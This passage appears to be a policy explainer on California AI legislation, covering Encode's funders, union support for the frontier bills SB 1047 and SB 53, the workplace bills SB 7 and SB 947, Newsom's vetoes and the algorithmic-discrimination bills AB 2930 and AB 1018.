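Encode then chose to reconcile with OpenAI. Revanur issued a statement calling some of the company's concerns reasonable. When 80,000 Hours asked whether OpenAI had intimidated her into it, she said that Encode would meet the company's lobbyists in every state and needed to be able to work with them. She said relations had since improved. OpenAI has backed the Illinois bill, which requires audits.

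### Funders and allies

Encode's finances are now partly public. In June 2024 Semafor reported that its funders included groups connected to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, whose network had also given early funding to the Economic Security Project. Larger sums from AI safety donors followed in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a $250,000 grant that February. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists another $516,000 recommended for Encode from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work. The grant and the recommendation total $766,000, a large sum for a group that had three full-time employees that October.

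The same round recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project. Tallinn was therefore the intended donor for three of the four organizations that co-sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53, all except Economic Security California Action. The fund's panel of evaluators for work on fairness recommended nothing for Encode, but this reveals little because the fund says its panels often strayed outside their own subjects.

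Critics who suspect that Encode has moved toward the safety side can also point out that Calvin was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's spokesperson on SB 1047 before joining Encode. Revanur now describes the group's purpose as building power "for the cause of AI safety", which is not how a civil-rights group would put it. She has become more cautious even on developers' accountability. The 2024 platform demanded liability for negligence, but in 2026 she called the word "politically toxic" and preferred to start by writing into law what some companies already do voluntarily.

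The critics are right that Encode moved toward catastrophic risk, but the evidence that donors caused the move is much weaker. Encode signed the joint letter in 2023 and was co-sponsoring SB 1047 by April 2024, well before either of the 2025 grants, and Revanur's account of changing her mind after ChatGPT fits those dates. The grants may still have made the change harder to reverse. But Encode has kept some of its broader agenda. Revanur said it is looking for candidates who take catastrophic risk seriously and also have ambitious plans on job loss and children's safety, and that few offer both.

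Encode largely accepts the other common criticism, that youth groups have few people to mobilize. It claimed nearly 900 members in October 2023 and 1,000 by May 2024, all under 25 and spread around the world, so any one legislative district would have few voters among them. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that unpaid students could produce a burst of calls to Congress but that it was "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes." She also disliked claiming to speak for a generation with such varied views on AI.

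In response, Encode stopped relying on its own members. It now brings together groups that already have a stake, such as bereaved mothers, musicians, actors and "family-first conservatives", and lets them speak for themselves. Billen runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. This approach gives a small staff far more reach than a thousand students could, but Encode can't make these groups turn up. Revanur acknowledged that it is easier to unite them against something they all oppose, such as federal preemption, than behind the same bill.

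## Why some unions endorsed California's frontier bills

Encode sought support for SB 1047 from unions, among other groups. On the day Newsom vetoed the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action named five unions that had supported it: SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW, which represents grocery and meatpacking workers) and the California Federation of Labor Unions (the state's AFL-CIO body). The five joined at different times, and some did much more work than others.

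### Who signed on and when

The Iron Workers, a construction union, were the first union to endorse the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" behind it, but the register for that April hearing lists only one union, the Iron Workers' district council for California. The register for the June hearing, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, also lists only one, SEIU California. The Iron Workers probably still supported the bill, because staff compile each register from the letters their own committee receives, and a group that doesn't write again can drop off.

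SEIU and the Iron Workers therefore went on record while legislators could still amend or kill the bill. SAG-AFTRA waited until the legislature had passed SB 1047 on August 29, when only the governor's decision remained. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) first reported the union's letter to Newsom on September 11. UFCW and the Federation most likely joined between mid-June and the veto on September 29, since neither is on the April or June register.

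Three of the five also backed SB 53. The California Legislature's committee analysis of September 11, 2025 lists the Federation, SEIU California and the Iron Workers as supporters, but not SAG-AFTRA or UFCW. Those two unions belong to the AFL-CIO and may have been content to let the Federation speak for them.

| Union | SB 1047 register, April 2024 | SB 1047 register, June 2024 | Sponsors' list at the veto, September 2024 | SB 53 register, September 2025 |
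|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Workers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SEIU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| UFCW | No | No | Yes | No |
| SAG-AFTRA | No | No | Yes | No |

Many of California's other large unions, including the Teamsters, are on none of these registers. Others clearly had staff following AI legislation, because they signed an October 3, 2025 letter urging Newsom to sign SB 7, a workplace AI bill (EFF 2025). The signers included the state bodies of AFSCME (government workers), the Machinists, and IATSE (film and stage crews), as well as the California Federation of Teachers, the California Nurses Association, the California School Employees Association and California Professional Firefighters.

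### The reasons they gave

SAG-AFTRA gave the fullest account of its reasons. When summarizing the arguments for the two bills, committee staff quoted the co-sponsors, start-ups and Anthropic at length, but never a union, so the motives of the other four unions are partly inferred.

SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 on the grounds of its members' safety. Its letter, as quoted by The Verge, began with harms that performers had already suffered, including deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. It then turned to the bill's requirement that developers test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called the bill "a measured first step". These harms and dangers are only loosely linked, since SB 1047 would have done nothing about deepfakes. The letter makes more sense as an argument from experience. Performers had watched companies release a technology first and deal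 with the victims later, and they did not want the same companies to handle a larger danger that way.

SEIU could have made a more direct case. Its members staff hospitals, and they have to cope with the patients when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers. But workplace safety doesn't fully explain which unions endorsed the bills. Nurses and firefighters would be among the first to respond to a mass-casualty attack, yet their main California unions do not appear on the registers.

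Distrust of technology companies probably did more to win union support, and it doesn't depend on believing that AI will escape human control. The comedian Adam Conover, who made a video for the SB 1047 campaign, dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". He supported the bill anyway because he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence* quotes similar language from the Federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, who spoke at a 2026 news conference on workplace AI of "Big Tech billionaires that are trying to buy our government". A union leader with that view has reason to support almost any enforceable rule on those companies.

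Unions also sign letters to help their allies. The Federation and SEIU work with progressive groups on many bills each year, and a letter takes an hour of someone's time. Unions rarely describe an endorsement as a favor, so this motive is hard to document. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, was more open about a related motive, telling The Verge that the group saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

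### Whistleblowers and contractors

The frontier bills come closest to a union's ordinary work in protecting employees who report dangers. In most nonunion jobs in the United States, an employer can fire someone for almost any reason. A union contract usually requires good cause and gives the worker a representative and an appeal, so a welder who complains about a bad scaffold has some defense against being fired for it. Few employees of AI developers have such a contract, but a whistleblower law gives them some of the same protection.

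Whistleblower protection also helps the public, because outsiders have trouble seeing what is wrong with an AI model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, analyzing SB 53, based the case for protection on how "complex and opaque" the models are and how little regulators oversee their development. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who were among the workers affected, backed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

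SB 1047's whistleblower protections expanded as the bill moved through the legislature. The April 2024 version covered employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the final version also covered employees who had good reason to think a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could report to the Labor Commissioner, the state office that handles wage and retaliation claims and that unions deal with regularly. The ban on retaliation also applied to a developer's contractors and subcontractors, so a developer could not avoid it by leaving the firing to one of them.

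The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to SB 53's whistleblower protections. They said the bill rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry" when state law already protected people who report illegal acts or unsafe working conditions. They added that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so a company could not know in advance which complaints the law would protect.

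Their first point overlooks the main case. A model that could help a stranger build a weapon is not an unsafe working condition for the engineer who notices it, and releasing it may be legal. Newsom's expert working group had similarly noted that a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. The second point is stronger, but it can support either side. SB 53 protects a report of danger only if the danger is "specific and substantial", and employees have to guess whether a court would agree before risking their jobs.

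Late amendments to SB 53 dropped contractors. The California Legislature's committee staff pointed out that these contractors include outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A client who dislikes their findings can easily punish them by not renewing the contract.

The amendments appeared in print only about a week before the September 11 analysis, so the Federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers may have endorsed the bill while it still protected contractors, which the final law does not do. None of them had moved to the opposition list by the date of the analysis.

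SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety complaints and to give each person who complains a monthly update on what the company is doing about it. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the new protection.

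SB 53 was also easier for labor to like than its final reputation suggests. In July 2025, the California Legislature's records still listed its subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". A union could have supported it for the employee protections and labor's seats on the CalCompute planning body without thinking much about catastrophic risk. The SB 53 endorsements are therefore weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than the SB 1047 endorsements.

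### The actors and the artists' letter

Actors had to fight over AI before most other workers did. SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023, and the studios' use of AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. The contract that ended the strike requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before creating a digital replica and to pay the performer for it. In 2024 the union took similar demands to the California legislature in two bills: AB 2602, on contracts for digital replicas of performers, and AB 1836, on replicas of dead performers.

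SB 1047 dealt with neither subject. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that it was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its own industry, and that the union's 2024 legislation tracker listed 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Jason George, a board member who had helped negotiate the strike settlement, explained the union's interest by calling actors "the canaries in the coal mine".

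In mid-September Newsom signed both replica bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters, with its leaders beside him. On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter asking him to sign SB 1047 as well. They included J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal. They thanked Newsom for the replica bills, then wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone". As evidence of the danger, they cited AI company employees who had warned about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They reminded Newsom that they had voted for him, and said they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

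The letter came from individuals and was separate from the union's own endorsement. Its signers included union president Fran Drescher, chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher and 12 members of the national board.

The sponsors encouraged this support but do not appear to have staged it. Their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, offered creators talking points, a draft script and feedback on their videos, and at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support before the letter came out. But a person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers had written the letter. Sean Astin, an actor on the union's board, also sent Newsom a detailed letter, arguing that the state still needed SB 1047 after the replica bills because no other bill tried to regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters behind them. He summarized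 well what set SB 1047 apart, which suggests that at least some of the signers had studied the bill.

The campaign was well suited to Newsom, who had said that the outcome on such bills "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom...* (2024). Some signers could expect him to take their calls, since Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign and Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him. But Democrats such as Pelosi and Khanna were urging a veto, and Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the letter. Even before the veto, according to The Verge's source, some of the celebrities felt he had "played them" by celebrating the replica bills so that a veto of what they called the "big one" would attract less notice.

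### How deep the support went

SAG-AFTRA got involved earlier with another bill that year, AB 1836. It sponsored the bill, and Jodi Long, its Los Angeles president, testified for it at a Senate hearing in July, as SAG-AFTRA (2024) announced. When AB 1836 passed, the union called both replica bills a legislative priority. For SB 1047, it sent a letter and made a public appeal on X, and its leaders campaigned with unusual visibility for two weeks. This was far more than a nominal endorsement, but it began after the legislature had finished.

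The union did not show the same interest in the next year's frontier bill. In 2025 it backed AB 412, which would require developers to disclose the copyrighted material they train on, according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*. That October, with Astin now its president, the union thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, a law protecting performers' likenesses, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse' With New Law* (2025) reported.

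The other four unions were much quieter. When the sponsors reacted to the veto, they offered reporters interviews with four SAG-AFTRA officers and board members but nobody from SEIU, UFCW, the Iron Workers or the Federation. SEIU and the Iron Workers do deserve credit, though, for supporting both bills early.

Testimony is a poor measure of how much the quieter unions cared, because hearings allow little time for it. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, one of the committees that considered SB 1047, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Everyone else could give only a name, an organization and a position. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors for the two places, so a supporting union had little chance of being a main witness.

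Lobbying disclosures can't settle the question either. Organizations that employ lobbyists in California file quarterly reports listing the bills they worked on and their total spending, but don't have to break that spending down by bill. A union that spent a day on SB 1047 and three months on a pension bill could list both the same way.

Unions' public actions are more revealing. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* reported that union leaders gathered in downtown San Francisco just before Labor Day in 2026 to press Newsom to sign nine bills, all about AI in the workplace.

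## California labor's own AI bills and Newsom's vetoes

The nine bills that union leaders pressed Newsom to sign in 2026 reflect a different view of AI's dangers. The California Federation of Labor Unions, whose affiliates have 2.3 million members, worries most about employers who already use software to watch, score and fire people. When the legislature passed the Federation's main bill that August, Federation president Lorena Gonzalez said that "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI", according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

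McNerney's office said there were more than 550 such products. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the same bill, describes one that ranks office workers by productivity and distraction, and another that tells hotel housekeepers what to do next. A third, Perceptryx, uses staff surveys and personnel data to calculate a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags where workers might organize, which gives unions a stake of their own. For *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente. Pillion, who has a hoarse voice, has struggled with software that scores her empathy.

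The case for putting these harms first is that they are already happening to people a union can name, and frontier bills don't cover them. That doesn't make catastrophic risk unimportant, and the Federation endorsed both California frontier bills. But more labor organizations backed the Federation's workplace bill, SB 7, than backed SB 53. Only three were on record for SB 53 in September 2025. More than 20 were on record for SB 7 that same day, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), including the Teamsters, the nurses and the firefighters, though not the Iron Workers. None of SB 53's three co-sponsors was on SB 7's list, so unions helped the frontier campaign that year but got little help in return.

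### How SB 7 would have worked

McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton, introduced SB 7 in December 2024 as the No Robo Bosses Act. The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), applied to private employers and to state and local government. It covered independent contractors as well as employees, and it set out a sequence of duties:

1. At least 30 days before using an automated decision system to help decide pay, schedules, tasks, discipline or other working conditions, the employer would have to tell affected workers in writing. The notice would describe the data involved, name the system's maker and state any quota it set. Employers already using such systems would have until April 2026.
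2. The employer could not rely solely on the system to discipline, fire or "deactivate" anyone, which means cutting a gig worker off from an app. If it relied primarily on the system, a human reviewer would have to examine the output and gather any other relevant evidence, such as personnel files, samples of work or witness interviews.
3. Along with the decision, the worker would get a second notice disclosing the system's role and naming a person to contact.
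4. Once a year, the worker could ask for a copy of the last 12 months of their own data that the system had mainly used in such a decision.

SB 7 would also have stopped employers from using these systems to infer protected traits such as religion, to profile or punish people for exercising their legal rights, or to judge workers mainly by customer ratings. The Labor Commissioner would have enforced it, and public prosecutors could have sued. The civil penalty would have been $500, though a court could have added punitive damages and attorney's fees. A union could have waived the whole law in its contract if the contract protected members from algorithmic management, and this would have given unions something more to bargain with.

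The Assembly committee's analysis describes AI cameras in delivery vans that marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost some of them a bonus. Without SB 7, a company could, in most nonunion jobs, fire a driver based on such a score alone, and she might never learn that the camera had misread the traffic.

Under SB 7, she would have known a month before the cameras arrived that they could affect her job. When her score fell, someone would have had to consider other information too, perhaps her supervisor's evaluations. Her dismissal notice would have mentioned the system, and she could have asked for a year of her data to see which days had counted against her. If the company had skipped the review, she could have complained to the Labor Commissioner.

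But SB 7 didn't require the reviewer to reach the right answer. A manager who gathered the other evidence, ignored it and fired the worker anyway would probably have complied with the bill. The worker would have had no right under SB 7 to correct the record, appeal or sue.

### What opponents cut, and why Newsom vetoed the rest

SB 7 included those rights when the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed it in spring 2025. The Assembly removed them that summer, along with the duties on software vendors and a ban on predicting workers' behavior. The table compares the spring version with the one Newsom vetoed and with SB 947, the bill's 2026 successor.

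| | SB 7, spring 2025 | SB 7 as vetoed | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on software vendors | Yes | No | No |
| Covers independent contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker's access to own data | Can see and correct it | Copy of 12 months' data | Description of the data |
| Right to appeal | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on predicting behavior | Yes | No | No |
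| Civil penalty | Per violation | Flat $500 | $500 per violation |
| Workers can sue | Yes | No | No |

About 70 organizations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed SB 7 in September 2025. They included TechNet, Chamber of Progress and Uber, but most were not technology companies. The list also included hospitals, grocers, winegrape growers, car washes, several associations of county governments and dozens of local chambers of commerce.

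Their best argument was that SB 7 covered too much. Its definition of an "employment-related decision" included scheduling and assigning tasks, so a café that used software to draw up shifts would have had to give its staff formal notice. They also pointed out that customer ratings may be the only record of how well an independent contractor works. Some of their other objections were out of date. The September analysis still quotes employers warning that workers could sue and that a late worker could "correct" the time records to show punctual arrival, although the Assembly had already removed both rights.

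Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He said he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (HR Dive). He also said the bill's restrictions were too broad and that it did not directly address misuse. He wanted to see how well California's recently adopted regulations on automated decisions worked before signing a new law, according to the National Law Review. CalChamber (2025) thanked him and asked for a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

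The complaint about notices was fair, since the definition excluded spam filters and calculators but not shift-planning software. The complaint about misuse is harder to accept, because a ban on firing people solely by algorithm, or on using software to punish those who exercise their rights, addresses misuse about as directly as a rule can.

Labor's case for SB 7 was that a person should answer for a decision that takes away someone's livelihood. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* quotes the slogan for this argument, "bosses should have souls". Gonzalez had offered an explanation for Newsom's caution a year earlier, around the time of the SB 1047 veto. She told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), that his "favorite word is 'innovation'" and that he believed even smart regulations would slow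 California down.

SB 947 was the more effective reply. In it, the Federation and McNerney dropped the advance notices that Newsom had singled out but kept the human check on firing. Unions also told Newsom, who was expected to run for president, that their support would depend partly on what he did with their AI bills.

### Trucks, replicas and surveillance

Before SB 7's defeat, the Teamsters had twice persuaded the legislature to pass bills requiring a trained human operator aboard driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Newsom vetoed the first in 2023 and the second in 2024, saying each time that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these vehicles. Truck drivers had more at stake in those bills than in SB 7, which would have changed how employers fire workers but would not have required them to keep human drivers.

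| Year | Bill | What it would do | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AB 316 | Require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks | Vetoed |
| 2024 | AB 2286 | Require the same, in a second attempt | Vetoed |
| 2024 | AB 2602 and AB 1836 | Protect living and dead performers from unauthorized digital replicas | Signed |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Require notices and human review for automated decisions about workers | Vetoed |
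| 2025 | AB 1331 | Ban surveillance of workers in private, off-duty areas and switch off tracking tools when they are off duty | Had not reached Newsom |
| 2025 | SB 683 | Strengthen performers' control of their likenesses | Signed |

Newsom vetoed the bills that would have restricted how whole industries use AI. Those he signed protected a specific group from a specific abuse, and the film studios had already accepted similar terms for digital replicas in the 2023 strike settlement.

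### The 2026 session

The sponsors of the nine bills on labor's 2026 slate included the Federation, the Teamsters, SAG-AFTRA, the California Nurses Association and the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Johnson reported that Newsom signed seven and vetoed two. Both vetoed bills would have protected health care workers.

SB 947 passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on September 30, the last day he could. It takes effect in July 2027. The legislature cut the bill heavily before passing it. In April it still let workers sue, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*. In June it still covered contractors, banned some predictions of workers' behavior and required an independent investigation before an employer could fire someone mainly on a system's output. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, has none of these provisions.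 Instead, a human must "corroborate" the decision, and may use the same data that produced the output.

Another late change may matter to unions in particular. SB 7 would have barred employers from using a system either to predict whether workers would exercise their legal rights or to punish them for doing so. SB 947 bars employers from using one to "predict and take adverse action", so a company that bought a Union Vulnerability Index and only studied the results could argue that it had done nothing illegal.

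Yet SB 947 is stronger than SB 7 where SB 7 was weakest. An employer may not discipline or fire anyone based on system output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. If the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used a system to make such a decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The delivery driver would get no warning about the cameras and only a description of her data. But if a manager watched the footage and saw another car cut her off, he could not lawfully use the system's output to fire her. The bill would not protect her if she were a contractor.

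The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed the other labor-backed AI laws that Newsom signed that month. They include:

- SB 951, which requires employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs that already require advance notice, and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring.
- AB 1883, which bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.
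- AB 1331, the surveillance bill left over from 2025, which now covers only workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1979, a nurses' union bill that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions.
- SB 928 and AB 2148, which protect California State University faculty and public school staff from replacement by AI.
- AB 1609, a CWA bill that gives customers who ask for a human service representative one within 15 minutes.

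The Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). But SB 951 is mild. Under it, workers learn why they are losing their jobs, but the bill doesn't stop the layoff or add to their severance pay. The job guarantees in SB 928 and AB 2148 go much further, but they cover public institutions, where unions are strong and the state is ultimately the employer.

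Gonzalez said Newsom was "catching up with the overwhelming sentiment of the American people on AI" and that health care still needed rules. The AFL-CIO would not yet discuss an endorsement. Newsom, who leaves office in January, did not rule out calling legislators back for a special session on AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI* (2026).

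### Whether Newsom preferred frontier bills

Newsom signed SB 53, the bill about catastrophic risk, on September 29, 2025, and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. Both bills had already lost their toughest provisions.

But the two bills differed greatly in reach. SB 53's main duties fall on a few large developers, while SB 7 would have applied to any employer that used a covered system, in a state where nearly 17 million people work for wages or salaries. SB 7's opponents were spread across every district. Organized opposition to SB 53 came mainly from business and technology associations, and Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, supported it. The difference was also reflected in the Assembly votes. SB 53 passed 59 to 7, while SB 7 passed 45 to 17, four votes more than it needed, with 18 members not voting.

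SB 7 would also have cost the state money. The Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that, with higher costs if it received more than a few dozen complaints a year. State agencies would also have had to comply as employers. Fiscal staff calculated that if ten agencies each hired two people at $150,000 per person, the cost would be $3 million a year. That example was probably too high for the final version, because it allowed for appeals that the Assembly had removed. SB 53 put no comparable duties on the state as an employer.

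Newsom also wanted to wait for existing rules to work when he vetoed bills other than labor's AI bills. The California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) collects his messages from that season, and duplication is among his most common reasons. He cited it against a bill on unpaid wages the day he vetoed SB 7, and against bills on methane and power outages earlier that month.

The strongest evidence that Newsom didn't prefer frontier bills to labor's is his veto of SB 1047 in 2024, after he had signed the actors' two replica bills. He did the reverse in 2025. In both fields he vetoed an ambitious bill and signed a narrower one about a year later, SB 53 after SB 1047 and SB 947 after SB 7. In 2026 he signed bills for both causes, approving most of labor's slate and a pair of bills that CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) described as fostering more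 monitoring of AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney also had a hand in that pair, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news story republished by his office.

Newsom's record therefore looks more like a preference for narrow bills than for frontier bills. The driverless truck vetoes only partly fit this pattern, because those bills covered just one kind of vehicle and he vetoed both. He may also have been less willing to slow a California industry than to regulate how managers use its products. The unions' threat to withhold support for a presidential run probably also helped them in 2026, but SB 947 was much narrower than SB 7, so nobody can tell how much of his change of mind was due to politics.

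### Taking the bills to other states

The AFL-CIO wants other states to use California's new laws as a model. Its State Federation AI Task Force has two co-chairs, Gonzalez and Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO. On the day Newsom signed the bills, Lynch said it was "time for Massachusetts to act". Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's national president, called the bills an essential step toward giving workers a say in AI nationwide and said they had survived "a massive corporate lobbying campaign".

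SB 947 would be fairly easy for other states to copy. It is short, needs no new agency, and includes the concessions that finally persuaded a cautious governor to sign it. A state that copies it word for word will also copy its gaps, including the missing protection for gig workers. Enforcement may be harder to reproduce. Workers can't sue under SB 947, so its value depends on a well-staffed labor agency or a willing prosecutor, and not every state has one. Legislatures that consider it in early 2027 will have no evidence from California, where the law doesn't apply until July.

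## Why many civil-rights groups put discrimination bills first

California's new workplace laws mostly protect people who already have a job. Many civil-rights groups have been more concerned with software that helps decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care. California's two main bills on the subject, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025 and 2026, came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from San Ramon who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee when it considered SB 1047 and SB 53. Neither of her bills became law.

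### Harm that has already happened

Supporters of AB 1018 cited examples of biased software. SEIU California and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology's effects on housing and work, sponsored the bill. Their coalition's letter, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025), described lending models that were twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile, and health care software that significantly underestimated the needs of Black patients. A year earlier, the coalition behind AB 2930 had pointed to software that wrongly rated Black defendants as twice as likely as white defendants to reoffend, according to the committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024).

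In both years committee staff also described Amazon's experimental hiring tool. Engineers trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and by 2015 the company realized that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The public found out in October 2018, when Reuters published the accounts of five people familiar with the project. Amazon could find the bias because it had the tool and the data, but an applicant with only a rejection email would have had no reason to suspect it.

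Opponents replied that discrimination is already illegal. Google argued that if existing civil-rights laws don't clearly cover AI, legislators should clarify them instead of creating separate standards for people and software. A business coalition's *CA AB 2930 Coalition Opposition Letter* (2024), published by the technology trade association CCIA, agreed that companies should reduce bias but said that human decisions are biased too. That is true, and some software is probably fairer than the manager it replaces. But a vendor can sell the same flawed tool to hundreds of employers, so it can affect far more applicants than a biased manager in one office.

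Bauer-Kahan responded to the legal point in KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, saying that the state has strong protections against discrimination, "but under these systems we need more information." Worker, consumer and civil-rights groups warned in Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 Support if Amended Letter* (2024) that unless companies had to keep records, people might be unable to prove even clear discrimination. Bauer-Kahan also made a concession to Google by changing the bill's definition from "unjustified" to "unlawful" differences in treatment. After that change, AB 2930 would mainly have made companies look for discrimination that was already illegal.

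This is a strong case for acting on discrimination first, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. It is a weaker reason to delay frontier bills, since legislators who wait for documented victims of a mass-casualty event will act too late to prevent it. SB 53's supporters, like supporters of discrimination bills, also wanted companies to disclose risks that outsiders can't see.

### How a discrimination bill works

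Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company that screens applicants with software. The tool passes 300 of the men (60 percent) and 200 of the women (40 percent). Dividing 40 by 60 gives a ratio of 0.67. Under the four-fifths test in federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass 240 women (48 percent), 40 more than it does. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the tool measures something the job requires.

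AB 1018, as it stood in early July 2025, would have dealt with this tool in several steps:

1. Before selling the tool, the vendor would evaluate its accuracy and record whether it was reasonably likely to have a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group even if nobody intended them. The vendor would also record what it had done to reduce that risk. An outside auditor would check whether the vendor had complied.
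2. The vendor would give the employer the results, along with instructions for using the tool.
3. Before making a final decision, the employer would tell each applicant that it was using the tool, which personal characteristics the tool considered and whether a person would review the output. Applicants could usually opt out.
4. Within five days of the decision, the employer would explain the tool's role. The applicant could then correct wrong information and appeal.
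5. The attorney general, local prosecutors, the Civil Rights Department or the Labor Commissioner could sue for up to $25,000 per violation. The applicant could not sue under the bill.

If a court counted 40 rejected women as 40 violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, the same as SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

AB 2930 was stricter on one point. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the vendor could not sell the tool, and the employer could not use it, until someone had reduced the risk. The committee's account of AB 1018 includes no such ban, so an employer could apparently have seen the 0.67, bought the tool anyway and risked liability under existing discrimination law.

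Pass rates also miss some kinds of discrimination. The letter published by Consumer Reports cited software that relies on traits closely correlated with race or sex, and tools that disabled applicants can't use. A tool could pass men and women at the same rate and still shut out blind applicants.

A frontier bill would almost certainly not cover this hiring tool. If the vendor used 10^20 operations to train it, that is a millionth of the computing power in California's threshold for a frontier model. The vendor might instead build the tool on a frontier model from a company that SB 53 regulates, but that would not help the rejected women, because unfair hiring is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it affects.

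### The fight over loopholes

In the April 2024 letter on AB 2930, fifteen groups said they would support the bill only if Bauer-Kahan amended it. Their main worry was that it covered only tools designed to be a "controlling factor" in a decision. Companies could avoid the bill's requirements if a vendor added a disclaimer to its marketing or an employer had someone rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. The groups had evidence from New York City, whose law on AI hiring tools has a similar limit. Researchers from Cornell, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had found few companies doing the audits or making the disclosures the city required.

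The groups also wanted individuals to be able to sue, and they opposed a "right to cure", which lets a company avoid some penalties by fixing a violation after the government gives notice. California's consumer privacy law had such a rule for its first four years, during which the state brought one enforcement action. The signers asked Bauer-Kahan to leave out the management of existing employees, so that unions could help write separate rules. McNerney's SB 7 proposed such rules the next year.

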